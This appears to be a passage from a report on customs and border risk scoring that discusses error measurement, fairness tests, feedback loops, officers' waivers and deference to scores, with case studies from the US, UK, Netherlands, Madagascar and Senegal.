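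Missed contraband affects the measured rates differently depending on whether officers miss it in flagged or unflagged shipments. Suppose that in the million-shipment example, officers detect contraband in only 80% of the shipments they open that contain it, whether flagged or not. They make 480 finds among flagged shipments, and the weighted random sample gives an estimate of 320 contraband shipments that the score failed to flag. The estimated true positive rate is still 60%, but the hit rate falls from 5.7% to 4.5% and the agency underestimates the amount of smuggling.

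But officers may search a flagged shipment more carefully than a randomly selected one. If they find 90% of the contraband in flagged shipments and 50% in random ones, they make 540 finds among the flagged shipments and about two among the random ones. Scaled up, those two finds represent 200 misses, and the estimated true positive rate rises to 73%. To avoid this error, officers would have to search both groups equally thoroughly, preferably without knowing why the system selected each shipment.

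Corruption is harder to correct for. An officer who takes bribes from a particular importer will report that its shipments are clean whether they were selected by score or at random. More random inspections will not help if the same officer carries them out, so the agency would need a second officer to repeat some of the inspections.

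## Testing a risk score for unfair treatment

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. A score might wrongly flag 1% of all honest shipments but 10% of those from new importers, who would then face far more delay and expense than established competitors. An agency can detect this only by measuring the error rate for each group separately.

### Which groups are at risk

Scores based on past records tend to put small and new importers at a disadvantage. Senegal's plan to inspect everything from unregistered traders is an example. A single detected fraud also raises an importer's score more when it has filed few declarations. One fraud in five declarations gives a fraud frequency of 0.2, while one in 5,000 gives 0.0002. If Senegal's score gave its four criteria equal weight and the other three frequencies were zero, the importer with five declarations would score 0.05,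 five times the inspection threshold. It would have to file more than 20 further declarations without a finding to fall below it.

A risk score can also count a country's record against an individual trader. According to Geourjon and colleagues, the goods' country of origin and the country they arrive from are among the criteria that customs services use most often. An exporter can improve its own record but has little influence over its country's.

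For travellers, the main concern is unfair treatment based on nationality or ethnicity. The evidence is better for travellers than for cargo because travellers and campaign groups have taken border agencies to court over racial discrimination.

Unequal treatment can be fair. For example, an importer that officers have repeatedly caught cheating should expect more inspections. But a group has good reason to complain if it faces more inspections than its risk justifies. The law may also forbid a criterion such as race even if it would help predict violations.

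### How a score can confirm a false suspicion

Suppose two groups of importers, A and B, each file 10,000 declarations, 2% of which are fraudulent. Customs has long distrusted group A, so it inspects 20% of group A's declarations and 2% of group B's. It chooses the declarations at random within each group, and officers recognise every fraud they inspect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations filed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
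| Fraudulent declarations | 200 | 200 |
| Inspections | 2,000 | 200 |
| Frauds found | 40 | 4 |
| Finds ÷ declarations filed | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Finds ÷ inspections | 2% | 2% |

The fraud frequency divides the number of frauds found by the number of declarations filed, which makes group A look ten times as risky as group B. Dividing by the number of inspections instead shows that the two groups are equally risky.

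Acting on this mistake can produce data that appear to confirm it. If customs divides next year's 2,200 inspections in proportion to the fraud frequencies, group A will again get 2,000 and group B 200, and officers will again find about 40 frauds in group A and four in group B. If customs inspects only the group with the higher frequency, group A will get all 2,200 inspections, and group B's recorded fraud will fall to zero because officers will no longer inspect that group.

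This feedback loop can also hide a real change. If fraud in group B triples to 6%, 200 inspections will find about 12 cases, a frequency of 0.12%. Group B will still look less than a third as risky as group A, although its importers now cheat three times as often.

Dividing by inspections gives the right answer here only because customs chose the declarations at random. Officers usually start with the most suspicious ones. Suppose each group has 500 suspicious declarations, which contain half of its 200 frauds. In group B, officers have time to inspect only 200 declarations, all of them suspicious, and find 40 frauds, a hit rate of 20%. In group A, they inspect all 500 suspicious declarations and 1,500 ordinary ones, and find about 116 frauds, a hit rate of 5.8%. Group B looks more than three times as risky, although the two groups cheat equally often.

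### Why equal hit rates do not prove fairness

The easiest test is to compare hit rates, because an agency can usually calculate them from its existing records. If officers find violations in a much smaller share of one group's inspections, they may be inspecting that group on weaker evidence.

However, a system can treat two groups very unequally even when their hit rates are equal. In the table above, the hit rate is 2% in both groups, but an honest importer in group A is ten times as likely to be inspected as one in group B.

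Equal hit rates can also hide a double standard. In the next example, the agency has 700 shipments from two countries, and we know the true chance that each contains a violation.

| Chance of a violation | Shipments from country X | Shipments from country Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 300 |

Officers examine all 200 shipments from country X but only the 200 riskier ones from country Y. They find about 50 violations in each group, so both hit rates are about 25%. But they examined some shipments from X that had a 10% chance of a violation and released shipments from Y that had the same chance.

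If the officers had instead examined every shipment with a chance above 20%, the hit rates would have been 40% for country X and 25% for country Y. Someone comparing only these rates would conclude that the officers were too hard on country Y, although they applied the same standard to both.

Comparing shipments that scored just above the threshold reduces this problem. If violations are much rarer among one group's shipments at that score, the system probably overstates the group's risk.

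### Other tests

An agency can also compare error rates between groups. In the two-group example, customs inspects 1,960 of the 9,800 honest declarations in group A, a false positive rate of 20%, but only 196 of the 9,800 in group B, or 2%. The groups have equal hit rates, so comparing hit rates alone would miss this difference.

The true positive rate shows whether the score catches a larger share of one group's violations than another's. In the Nigerian test, DATE found a larger share of the frauds by new importers than of the frauds by the most active importers. To judge whether it treated newcomers fairly, one would also need to know how many honest newcomers it flagged.

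A score with equal error rates across groups can still have unequal hit rates (the share of flagged shipments that contain a violation) if violations are more common in one group. Suppose a score flags 60% of violations and 1% of honest shipments in both groups. If 2% of shipments in one group and 0.5% in the other contain a violation, the hit rates will be 55% and 23%. Changing the threshold for one group to equalise the hit rates would make the error rates unequal, so the agency has to decide which inequality matters more. For an honest trader, the false positive rate is more relevant, because it is the chance that an honest shipment will be flagged.

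Analysts can also test for proxies, which are data that indirectly reveal a person's or company's group. Deleting nationality from a model may change little if the model still uses place of birth. For cargo, a supplier's address or a shipping route can indicate the country of origin. Analysts can check how well the remaining data predict the deleted characteristic, and whether the model still flags the same people or shipments after the deletion.

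Random inspections within each group give the best estimate of its true risk, but small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Four frauds in 200 random inspections could come from a true rate of about 0.6% to 5%. The sample must also be random. Government Executive's *Customs, INS told to improve random inspection programs* (2001) describes a GAO visit to Los Angeles airport, where an inspector watching two lines of passengers said he always made his "random" selection from the same line. If the two lines contained different kinds of passengers, the results would be misleading.

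Published fairness tests of cargo scores are rare. In November 2023, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee (2023) asked CBP whether it tested the AI it uses in its trade work for bias, before and after introducing it, and whether importers could challenge the results.

### Searches of airline passengers in the United States

In the late 1990s, some airline passengers sued the U.S. Customs Service, claiming that inspectors had singled them out through discriminatory practices. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) analysed the roughly 102,000 personal searches of arriving air passengers in fiscal years 1997 and 1998. Inspectors chose whom to search, but the same tests for unfair treatment apply when a computer chooses.

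About 95% of the searches were patdowns, and 3% of these found contraband. Strip searches found it 23% of the time and x-rays 31%. GAO then compared passengers by race and sex and reported the results as "likelihoods", which a footnote describes as odds ratios. The table gives percentages calculated by treating these figures as odds.

| US citizens, fiscal year 1998 | Strip-searched | Strip searches that found contraband | X-rayed | X-rays that found contraband |
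|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 7.6% | 16% | 0.7% | 37% |
| Black women | 12.4% | 22% | 6.0% | 22% |
| Hispanic women | 5.8% | 31% | 2.6% | 25% |
| White men | 7.6% | 20% | 0.5% | 37% |
| Black men | 4.8% | 38% | 4.4% | 37% |
| Hispanic men | 2.1% | 37% | 1.9% | 25% |

Among passengers selected for a search, Black women were more than eight times as likely as White women to be x-rayed (GAO rounded the figure to nine), but the x-rays found contraband less often, in 22% of cases against 37% for White women. GAO wrote that Black women were less than half as likely to be carrying contraband, but that figure compares odds, and the gap in hit rates is smaller.

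However, inspectors strip-searched White men more often than Black men, and found contraband on the White men about half as often. The data therefore show that the groups inspectors searched most intrusively were often not the ones most likely to be carrying contraband, but not that inspectors searched every minority group too much.

GAO could not establish why. It had no racial data on the other passengers, about 140 million, so it could not test who was selected for a search. It also did not know where each passenger's flight had come from, which inspectors often considered. In a sample of 70 search reports, arrival from a country known as a source of drugs made up 15% of the reasons inspectors gave for a patdown. The main analysis also used only the 66% of records that had no missing data.

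Customs responded that it was pleased GAO had found no pattern of discrimination. GAO replied that it had not assessed discrimination. Two years later, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) still said that GAO had not found unfair or discriminatory selection.

#### What changed after the reforms

In 1999, Customs began requiring a supervisor's approval for patdowns, except urgent weapons checks, and a port director's approval for medical searches such as x-rays. It replaced a list of 43 suspicious signs with six broad categories, such as nervous behaviour and inconsistent answers. It also made inspectors record the race and sex of everyone they searched.

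Searches fell from 23,108 in fiscal year 1999 to 9,013 in 2000. The hit rate rose from 5.7% to 14.0%, then to 17.3% in the first half of fiscal year 2001, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, which did not verify the data. These rates imply that Customs found about 1,320 violations in 1999 and 1,260 in 2000, nearly as many with 61% fewer searches. Seizures of cocaine, heroin and ecstasy from searched passengers rose from 514 to 645.

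This is strong evidence that many of the earlier searches had been unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the remaining ones were fair. Searches of Black passengers fell by 43%, compared with about 60% for White, Latin and Asian passengers. Black passengers' share of the searches with a recorded race rose from 21% in 1999 to 27% in 2000 and 32% in the first eight months of fiscal year 2001. Better records may explain part of the change, because inspectors had not recorded race in 2,666 of the 1999 searches.

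The inspector general concluded that Customs would need to know the race of all arriving travellers to show statistically that it ignored race. The agency would also have to compare how often searches of each group succeeded. National figures could still mislead, because a difference between racial groups might partly reflect the airports they used. In fiscal year 2000, the share of searches that succeeded ranged from 2.7% in San Francisco to 51.7% in Miami. A fair test would compare passengers within the same airport and, ideally, on similar flights.

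### The UK's visa-streaming tool

In 2015, the UK Home Office introduced a Streaming Tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green for risk, using data that included nationality. *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a secret list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating. Foxglove had brought a legal challenge to the tool with the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants.

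JCWI argued that the tool discriminated directly on the grounds of race and created a feedback loop. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by JCWI's barristers at Monckton Chambers, describes the claim that officials were more likely to reject applicants of a "suspect" nationality, and that the Home Office then used the high rejection rate to justify keeping that nationality on the list.

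This loop is harder to break than the one in the two-group example, where an inspection reveals whether a declaration is fraudulent. A visa refusal is an official's judgment, which the red rating may have influenced, so dividing refusals by applications examined would not remove the bias. The Home Office would need a more independent measure, such as decisions by officials who had not seen the rating.

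The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case. The campaigners got the result they wanted, but no judge ruled on whether the tool was unlawful or whether the feedback loop existed.

At first, the replacement sorted applications by four facts about the applicant, such as recent travel and the cost of the trip relative to income. A list of nationalities returned in October 2021, and the following month the Home Office began to automate part of the process. Neal (2023) examined the new system in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, as the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration. The system relied on a ministerial authorisation, a legal instrument that permits closer scrutiny of listed nationalities.

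Nationalities qualified for the list through asylum claims or visa refusals. Visa officials do not control asylum claims, but refusals could create a feedback loop if closer scrutiny leads to more refusals.

Neal found that the system appeared to comply with equality law and that officials generally decided applications on their merits. He was less satisfied with some of the risk profiles, the combinations of characteristics that sent an application to a more senior official. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of past applicants who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. Everyone who matched the profile could expect a longer wait, but it did not require any additional check that might have identified the riskier applicants.

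Many profiles also used location, which Neal warned could be a proxy for religion or ethnic origin. The software searched for place names as applicants typed them, so two people from the same town could receive different treatment if they spelled its name differently. More than a fifth of the equality assessments supporting the profiles were past their review dates.

### Ethnicity in Dutch border checks

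The Royal Marechaussee, the Dutch military police, checks some people arriving from other EU countries to combat illegal migration and cross-border crime. Two citizens and several organisations, including Amnesty International, sued the state over the use of ethnicity in choosing whom to check, and the case reached judgment.

The Dutch military police used risk profiles in border checks. One profile, the "Nigerian money smuggler", described a fast-moving, well-dressed person with a "non-Dutch appearance", according to IamExpat's *Court bans racial profiling by Dutch military police during border checks*. The Independent reported that a lower court had allowed ethnicity as one criterion in 2021, as long as it was not the only one.

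On 14 February 2023, the Court of Appeal of The Hague overturned that decision in *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023). The judges found that the Marechaussee was making distinctions by race. Doing so "without objective and reasonable justification" was a particularly serious form of discrimination, according to the BBC's *Dutch border police told to stop ethnic profiling*. The state did not appeal, so the ruling became final, according to *Royal Marechaussee ruling final* by PILP-NJCM, one of the claimants.

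The difference between the two judgments matters for risk scores, which nearly always combine several criteria. In the invented weight set with a high-risk threshold of 60, a rule worth only 10 points decides the outcome for every case that would otherwise score between 50 and 59. A criterion can therefore be decisive without being the only one. Analysts can easily test for this in software by changing one entry, leaving the rest as they are and seeing whether the result changes, though they would still have to check for proxies.

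### What world trade law allows

The Dutch ruling concerns people's ethnicity. For goods, the main international rule is Article 7.4 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which requires members to design and apply risk management in a way that avoids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised restrictions on trade.

The rule allows some unequal treatment. The same article requires customs services to base risk management on suitable selection criteria, and its examples include the type and value of the goods, the trader's compliance record, the country of origin and the country of shipment. A customs service may therefore use the country of origin, but it needs a good reason for how it does so. The agreement does not specify how strong the evidence must be or how many extra inspections it would justify.

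### Country of origin as a warning sign

The United States charges different tariffs on goods from different countries, which gives some exporters a reason to disguise where their goods come from. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), published in August, is about goods, mainly from China, that pass through another country and then enter the United States under a false origin. It associates more than 40 countries with a high risk of this. They fall into three tiers, which are meant to show where enforcement should concentrate:

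- Large, diversified trading partners: Canada, the European Union, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan.
- Large exporters with closer economic ties to China: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam.
- Twenty-four smaller economies, such as Cambodia, Kenya, Panama and Switzerland.

The document also announces an AI "Detective Border", which would compare declared origins with shipping routes, ownership, factory capacity and X-ray images. One stated aim is to distinguish genuine foreign factories from illegal rerouting. The White House gives no error rates for the system, overall or by country.

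The list does not directly change what importers owe. Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) points out that the list imposes no new tariffs and leaves the rules of origin unchanged. The White House does not say whether CBP will add points to the risk scores of shipments from the listed countries. China, the EU and Singapore objected to the document within days, according to Ang's *China, the EU, and Singapore are pushing back* (2026).

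#### The case for using it

A false origin can save an importer a lot of money. The White House puts the average US tariff on Chinese goods at nearly 50%, while goods that qualify under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada may enter duty-free. Rerouting goods saves money only where tariffs differ in this way, so the declared country is some evidence of a motive for fraud. It is also available before the goods arrive, even for a company with no record.

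Trade data offer some support. The US Commerce Department looked for cases where a product entered a region of Mexico, India or Vietnam from China and the same type of product left that region for the United States in the same quarter. It estimated that about $67 billion of goods were rerouted this way in 2025, though some matches could involve different goods of the same type.

#### The case against

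Even if a country's risk is well above average, most of its exporters may be honest. Suppose 3% of shipments from listed countries have a falsely declared origin, compared with 1% from elsewhere. The risk is three times as high, but if customs held every shipment from the listed countries, 97% of the holds would be false alarms.

Nobody knows the real percentages. The White House cites five estimates of the trade involved, from $40 billion to $303 billion a year, and acknowledges that they measure different things. It also accepts that some of the shift away from China reflects legitimate changes in production. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reports that many companies moved some of their manufacturing out of China in response to the first Trump administration's tariffs.

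In *It Was a Great Scam While It Lasted*, Navarro (2026), the White House adviser whose office produced the list, describes a recliner made in a genuine Vietnamese furniture factory with thousands of workers. Its motor arrived finished from China, and he complains that the importer declares the motor as Vietnamese, which avoids 25 percentage points of tariff. A rule that adds points to everything from Vietnam would also affect furniture makers that use local parts. A rule about the motor and its supplier would be more precise.

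The list is also too broad. It includes many of the largest US trading partners, so a rule based on it would add the same points to most imports and do little to separate risky shipments from safe ones. For the smaller economies, the White House cites features such as cheap labour, free-trade zones and weak customs enforcement. These may create opportunities for fraud, but they are not evidence that a particular exporter has committed it. The White House also counts Chinese ownership or financing among the signs that goods are "China-linked". If the Detective Border gives this sign much weight, the sign could become a proxy for the owners' nationality and penalise lawful investment.

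A feedback loop is also possible. The White House says that shipments in which CBP found discrepancies after release rose from 93,744 in a period before President Trump's 2025 inauguration to 323,677 in an equal period after it. It does not say how many shipments CBP reviewed in each period, so the increase could reflect more fraud, more checking or both. If CBP now concentrates its checks on the listed countries, it will probably find more violations there, even if their exporters are no worse than others.

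#### When the criterion is justified

Using the country of origin is easiest to justify when the score combines it with the product, the route and the company's capacity to make the goods. A few points for a combination that past inspections have linked to fraud are easier to defend than a large penalty for the country alone. The points should also have a review date, because tariffs and trade routes change.

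CBP could test the criterion by randomly inspecting similar goods from listed and unlisted countries and checking their origin equally thoroughly. If the true violation rates were 3% and 1%, 1,000 inspections in each group would find about 30 and 10 violations, usually enough to confirm a difference. Origin fraud is harder to confirm than hidden drugs because the evidence may be in a factory's records abroad rather than in the container, so each inspection would cost more. But without such a sample, CBP could not tell whether its list identifies the riskiest countries or only the ones it checks most.

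## What officers do with the recommendation

What happens to a shipment depends partly on how much freedom officers have to depart from its risk score and how they use that freedom. They can reduce the harm from a poor score if they notice its mistakes, but even a fair and accurate score achieves little if they ignore it.

### The targeter's choices

CBP policy requires high-risk shipments to be examined by default. A targeter needs a waiver to release one without an examination, and the policy allows waivers on two kinds of grounds.

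A standard exception applies to a category of shipment that the policy lists in advance, and it is meant to leave little room for interpretation. CBP does not publish the list because it considers the categories sensitive. An articulable reason is any other explanation the targeter can give for why a particular shipment is not really high risk, such as an error in its data. The port director or an appointed deputy must approve a waiver for an articulable reason, and the policy requires targeters to use such waivers "judiciously".

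Targeters have more freedom to add examinations, and CBP expects them to use it. If a targeter sees a substantial risk that neither research nor an examination abroad can resolve, they may also ask the director of CBP's national cargo targeting centre to forbid loading the cargo onto a ship.

To get a waiver, a targeter has to find and record a reason. Leaving the hold in place doesn't require one, so following a high score is easier, even for a targeter who doubts it.

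### How targeters described their work

For its 2012 audit, GAO interviewed targeters at six units, which covered 15 ports and about 60% of the maritime shipments reaching the United States. The targeters were generally satisfied with ATS. Those at one unit said it filtered the data and let them concentrate on the important parts, and staff at two units said the scores helped them balance their workload.

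Targeters used the score as a starting point. They looked up companies in a commercial database of company locations, officers and assets, and could check foreign individuals in the State Department's visa and passport records. They also compared new shipments with recent seizures at their port. ATS lets them attach their conclusions to a shipment's record, where colleagues elsewhere can read them. This saves repeated work, though a mistaken note could mislead the next reader.

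Five of the six units went further than national policy required. They ran searches to make sure that a targeter reviewed every shipment before it arrived, whatever its score. These reviews may have been brief. The busiest location in GAO's 2015 audit received about 4.4 million shipments a year, or 12,000 a day, and spending one minute on each would take 200 hours of work a day.

Targeters at five units also ran their own searches after finishing their assigned work, such as searches for all shipments of a certain product or from a certain country. Some of these searches were for drugs, which the national security score is not designed to find.

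Officers disagreed about how much of this work a computer could take over. Some targeters feared that automation would waste their local knowledge. Some port officials GAO interviewed for a 2007 report on counterfeit goods thought nothing could replace a well-trained officer, while others pointed out that automated systems handle huge numbers of shipments better.

These accounts show how targeters believed they worked, but not how often research changed a decision or whether the change was right. CBP's waiver records should have provided some of that information.

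### The 2015 audit of waivers

CBP's data for fiscal years 2009 to 2013 showed that officers examined the vast majority of high-risk shipments. Fewer than 10% had either a waiver or no recorded outcome, according to GAO. There were fewer than 116,000 high-risk shipments a year, so fewer than 11,600 a year fell into this group. The data also showed that targeters reviewed the records of 99% of high-risk shipments before loading.

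CBP policy required officers to examine these shipments unless they had grounds for a waiver, so the high examination rate may only show that they followed the policy. Their close agreement with the score is not enough to establish automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, because the rate doesn't measure how carefully they considered each case.

#### Undefined exceptions

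GAO visited four targeting units that appeared to waive an especially large share of high-risk shipments. It asked officials there to define some of the standard exceptions, and their answers differed. The national policy named the exceptions without defining them, so each unit had developed its own definitions from experience.

As a result, one unit might waive an examination that another would require. GAO concluded that some units could be holding shipments unnecessarily and others releasing shipments they should have examined. Ports receive different kinds of cargo, which could explain some of the variation in their waiver rates, but without common definitions CBP could not tell how much.

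Some local variation is reasonable. In a later audit of cargo shipped outside containers, GAO found that inspection practices differed between seaports partly because of the available equipment and the size and type of the cargo. But some ports' methods may not have fully addressed the growing risk from large crates, which can hide contraband as well as containers can.

#### Reasons that CBP could not count

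All four units in the 2015 audit had a proper procedure for approving waivers, using either paper forms or email. They also sought approval for standard exceptions, although the policy did not require it. Their weakness was in recording their decisions.

In a February 2007 memorandum, CBP told targeters to choose a specific menu option for every waiver based on an articulable reason, then explain the reason in a comment. Some targeters did not know about the memorandum and chose other options. The national policy did not explain which option to choose, because CBP had last issued it before introducing the recording system.

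CBP therefore could not separate the two kinds of waiver in its data. It had told targeters to use articulable reasons judiciously but had no reliable count of how often they used them. The comments might have contained this information, but analysts could not easily extract it from thousands of free-text entries.

#### What had happened to 40 "waived" shipments

GAO also went through 40 shipments that CBP's data listed as waived and asked the units what had really happened.

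| Actual outcome | Shipments |
|---|---|
| Waived | 28 |
| Examined, but officers had not recorded it | 3 |
| Neither examined nor waived | 2 |
| Below the high-risk threshold on arrival | 5 |
| Carrier had deleted the bill of lading, so the shipment never came | 2 |

The two shipments that officers neither examined nor waived are the most worrying, because they bypassed both safeguards. In the three unrecorded cases, officers had examined the shipments, but staff at one unit were confused about who should record the examinations. GAO chose the 40 to cover a variety of waiver reasons, so the 30% error rate does not apply to all waivers.

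Some of these errors were also common in the full data. Shipments with deleted bills, or with scores that rose only after the importer had filed entry documents, made up 8% of those listed as waived and 48% of those listed as neither examined nor waived, the category from which GAO drew its other sample of 40.

GAO had another reason to doubt the number of high-risk shipments with neither an examination nor a waiver. In theory, it should equal the number of "gate outs", cases in which cargo on hold leaves the port without authorization or examination. Ports must report every gate out, but they had reported far fewer.

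#### Why the records matter

Suppose police find a weapon in a warehouse, in goods with a high risk score. If the file wrongly says "waived" when officers had in fact scanned the container, investigators will question the targeter instead of the person who read the image. If the score rose only after the container had left, the data may wrongly suggest that someone at the port ignored a warning. If officers waived the inspection without recording a reason, investigators cannot easily distinguish a sensible decision that turned out badly from carelessness or a favour to the importer.

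Good records also protect officers. A targeter who correctly ruled out a watch-list match can point to the evidence, even if the shipment later turns out to contain something else. This works only if the file preserves the score and data as they stood when the targeter decided, because both can change later.

### What self-inspections missed

CBP had its own check on these decisions. Port directors or their deputies regularly reviewed a sample of shipments and filled in a worksheet with three questions:

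- Did officers record their examination findings?
- Did they put every shipment at or above the threshold on hold?
- Did every such shipment undergo the required scans?

The worksheet had no question about whether waivers were justified. The samples would also have included few waived shipments. Each port checked 10 to 20 shipments, depending on the question. If fewer than 10% of high-risk shipments went unexamined, a random sample of 20 would include, on average, fewer than two unexamined shipments.

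Large and small ports checked roughly the same number of shipments, which could distort the national result. Suppose one port has 10,000 high-risk shipments and mishandles 10% of them, while another has 100 and mishandles none. Samples of 20 from each would suggest an overall error rate of about 5%, although the true rate is 9.9%.

CBP then calculated compliance by counting worksheets instead of shipments. In an invented example, 50 ports each check 20 shipments, and three ports find errors. CBP's method gives a compliance rate of 94% whether each of the three found one error or 20. Counting shipments would give 99.7% in the first case and 94% in the second.

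The reported rate was above 93% in 2011 and 2012, and the reviews led to only seven corrective actions nationwide. Based on these results, CBP decided to inspect itself every other year instead of annually. But in GAO's two samples of 40 shipments, officers had not properly recorded nine examinations or waivers. In May 2014, a review team hired by the Department of Homeland Security also recommended formal quality control of the field data. The CBP office in charge agreed "with reservations", saying that reminding ports of existing policy would fix the errors.

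CBP later acted on all four of GAO's public recommendations. From August 2015, a supervisor had to approve each articulable-reason waiver in the recording system. In December 2015, a new policy set criteria for the standard exceptions and named types of shipment that could not qualify. CBP also enlarged the self-inspection samples and added a question about waived shipments.

In May 2016, the recording system began producing a report for each port on how many high-risk shipments had arrived, how many had waivers and how many had no recorded event. Port directors must follow up on the missing records, according to GAO. The report can reveal a missing record, but a person still has to read a waiver to judge whether the reason for it was good.

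### Do people defer to automated advice?

Agreement between officers and a score is weak evidence of automation bias, because both may be right. A better test is to give people advice that conflicts with other evidence they have. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) did this in experiments in the Netherlands.

In one study, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, the first group should have followed the prediction more often, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

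The experiment would have shown no difference between the two sources even if participants had relied too heavily on both, so the result does not mean that they checked the advice well.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, again found no automation bias. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

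The researchers later repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither effect. They suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases had made officials more alert to bias. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not confirm it.

If selective adherence occurs in customs, human review could make inspections unfair even when the score is even-handed. Suppose a score flags 100 shipments from each of two countries, and 95 in each group are honest. Officers trust the second country more, so they are more willing to research its shipments, and they waive 40 honest ones, compared with ten from the first. They then examine 85 honest shipments from the first country and 55 from the second. An agency could look for this pattern by comparing waiver rates for shipments with similar scores and warning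 signs.

Officers deciding whether to hold a container work under quite different conditions from people judging a teacher in a survey. They make such decisions repeatedly, get some feedback from examinations and may have a queue of trucks waiting. Field studies show more directly what happens under those conditions.

### Better information for inspectors in Madagascar

Customs inspectors in Madagascar have more power than CBP's targeters. They can send a declaration to the red channel for a physical examination, and they also decide whether its value is correct and how much duty the importer owes. A few dozen inspectors handle most of the country's sea trade, and each oversees about $10 million in revenue a year.

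*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) examines two kinds of advice for these inspectors. The more detailed kind came from GasyNet, a public-private partnership that gives every declaration a risk score. For about 6% of declarations, its specialists also wrote a report on what the goods should cost, with supporting evidence.

Declarations with a report were already riskier than the rest, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The researchers instead used differences between ports in how often declarations with the same risk score received a report. The estimate is valid only if those differences affected inspectors solely through the reports.

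A randomized trial at eight seaports tested the other kind of advice from October 2018 to February 2019. Each working day, a computer picked 24 high-risk declarations at random, and the customs service's risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. Ideally, the unit cited similar past imports, suggested a price and told the inspector what to check. Other declarations carried a message that auditors would review the inspector's work afterwards.

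The table shows the estimated effects. The estimates for comments and tags come from declarations without a GasyNet report, of which 992 had comments, 196 had tags and 4,733 served as the comparison group.

| | GasyNet price report | Detailed comments | Monitoring tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scan | +10.3 points | +10.6 points | Increased |
| Chance of recorded fraud | +21.7 points | +3.1 points | No significant change |
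| Tax collected | +5.2% | +1% | No significant change |

Each price report cost about $250 and brought in an average of $441 in extra tax. The comments had a smaller effect but needed no additional staff. For every 100 declarations with comments, inspectors scanned about 11 more and recorded about three more frauds.

Before the trial, the risk unit often left no comment or copied GasyNet's advice. During the trial, its comments more than doubled in length and mentioned a price far more often. Only comments with specific figures or references to past transactions led to significant improvements.

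#### Why good advice was not enough

Inspectors corrected much less undervaluation than the reports identified. When an importer declared half of the reference price, a full correction would have doubled the declared value. Inspectors raised it by about 22% on average if less than $10,000 in tax was at stake, and by only about 10% if more was. Chalendard and colleagues see this as a sign of corruption, because honest inspectors would have had good reason to be stricter when more tax was at stake.

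The incentives support that interpretation. Inspectors earned about $11,000 a year plus a share of the fines they issued, and the best performer at the main port could win a $1,000 bonus each quarter. A senior official told the researchers that some inspectors took more than $200,000 a year in informal payments. Only 6% of inspectors surveyed said the service punished unethical behaviour.

This may also explain why the monitoring tags led to more scans but no more recorded fraud. An auditor can easily see whether an inspector ordered a scan, so a dishonest inspector can order one and still accept a false price. The tags also carried no announced penalty, and inspectors may have expected the coming presidential election to bring in new managers. With only 196 tagged declarations, the trial could have missed a small effect.

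Recorded fraud is an imperfect measure because an inspector might accuse an honest importer to extract a bribe. Traders reported a few cases of inspectors using the trial to demand more money, but the researchers found no sign of a widespread increase. The comments may also have worked partly by making inspectors easier to audit, since an inspector who ignored a written price would have more to explain.

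#### Choosing the inspector

Someone who wants a false declaration to pass can also try to influence which inspector receives it. Madagascar's rules required random assignment, and *Corruption in Customs* (2021) looked for departures from it at the main port. If assignment is random, no broker's declarations should go to the same inspector more often than chance would predict.

Declarations assigned to inspectors in suspicious ways carried a higher risk of tax evasion. Yet inspectors were less likely to record fraud in them and cleared them faster. When the customs service handed assignment over to a third party, a new form of manipulation appeared.

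The World Bank says the later combination of individual performance contracts and continual data analysis at the port helped detect corrupt people and practices. The study is a warning to border agencies elsewhere that a tamper-proof score offers little protection if someone can still choose who acts on it.

### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

The Madagascar trial tested advice to inspectors, while a large experiment in Senegal tested whether an algorithm could replace tax inspectors' judgment in choosing which firms to audit. Inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme, and a transparent risk score selected the other half.

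Inspectors selected audits better than the algorithm did, according to *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Another version of the paper puts the gap in detected evasion at 89%, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

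An earlier analysis helps explain the result. Bachas and Brockmeyer (2021), in *How to target enforcement at scale?*, found that both methods uncovered similar rates of evasion, but inspectors chose larger firms and therefore imposed larger fines. This resembles the choice in DATE between ranking declarations by probability of fraud and ranking them by expected extra duty.

The later paper estimates that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so a better algorithm might have reduced the inspectors' advantage but probably not eliminated it. The researchers attribute that advantage to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

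The lower completion rate also matters because an audit that never takes place finds nothing, however good the reason for selecting it. An agency comparing audits selected by a score with those chosen by its officers should therefore check whether officers put the same effort into both.

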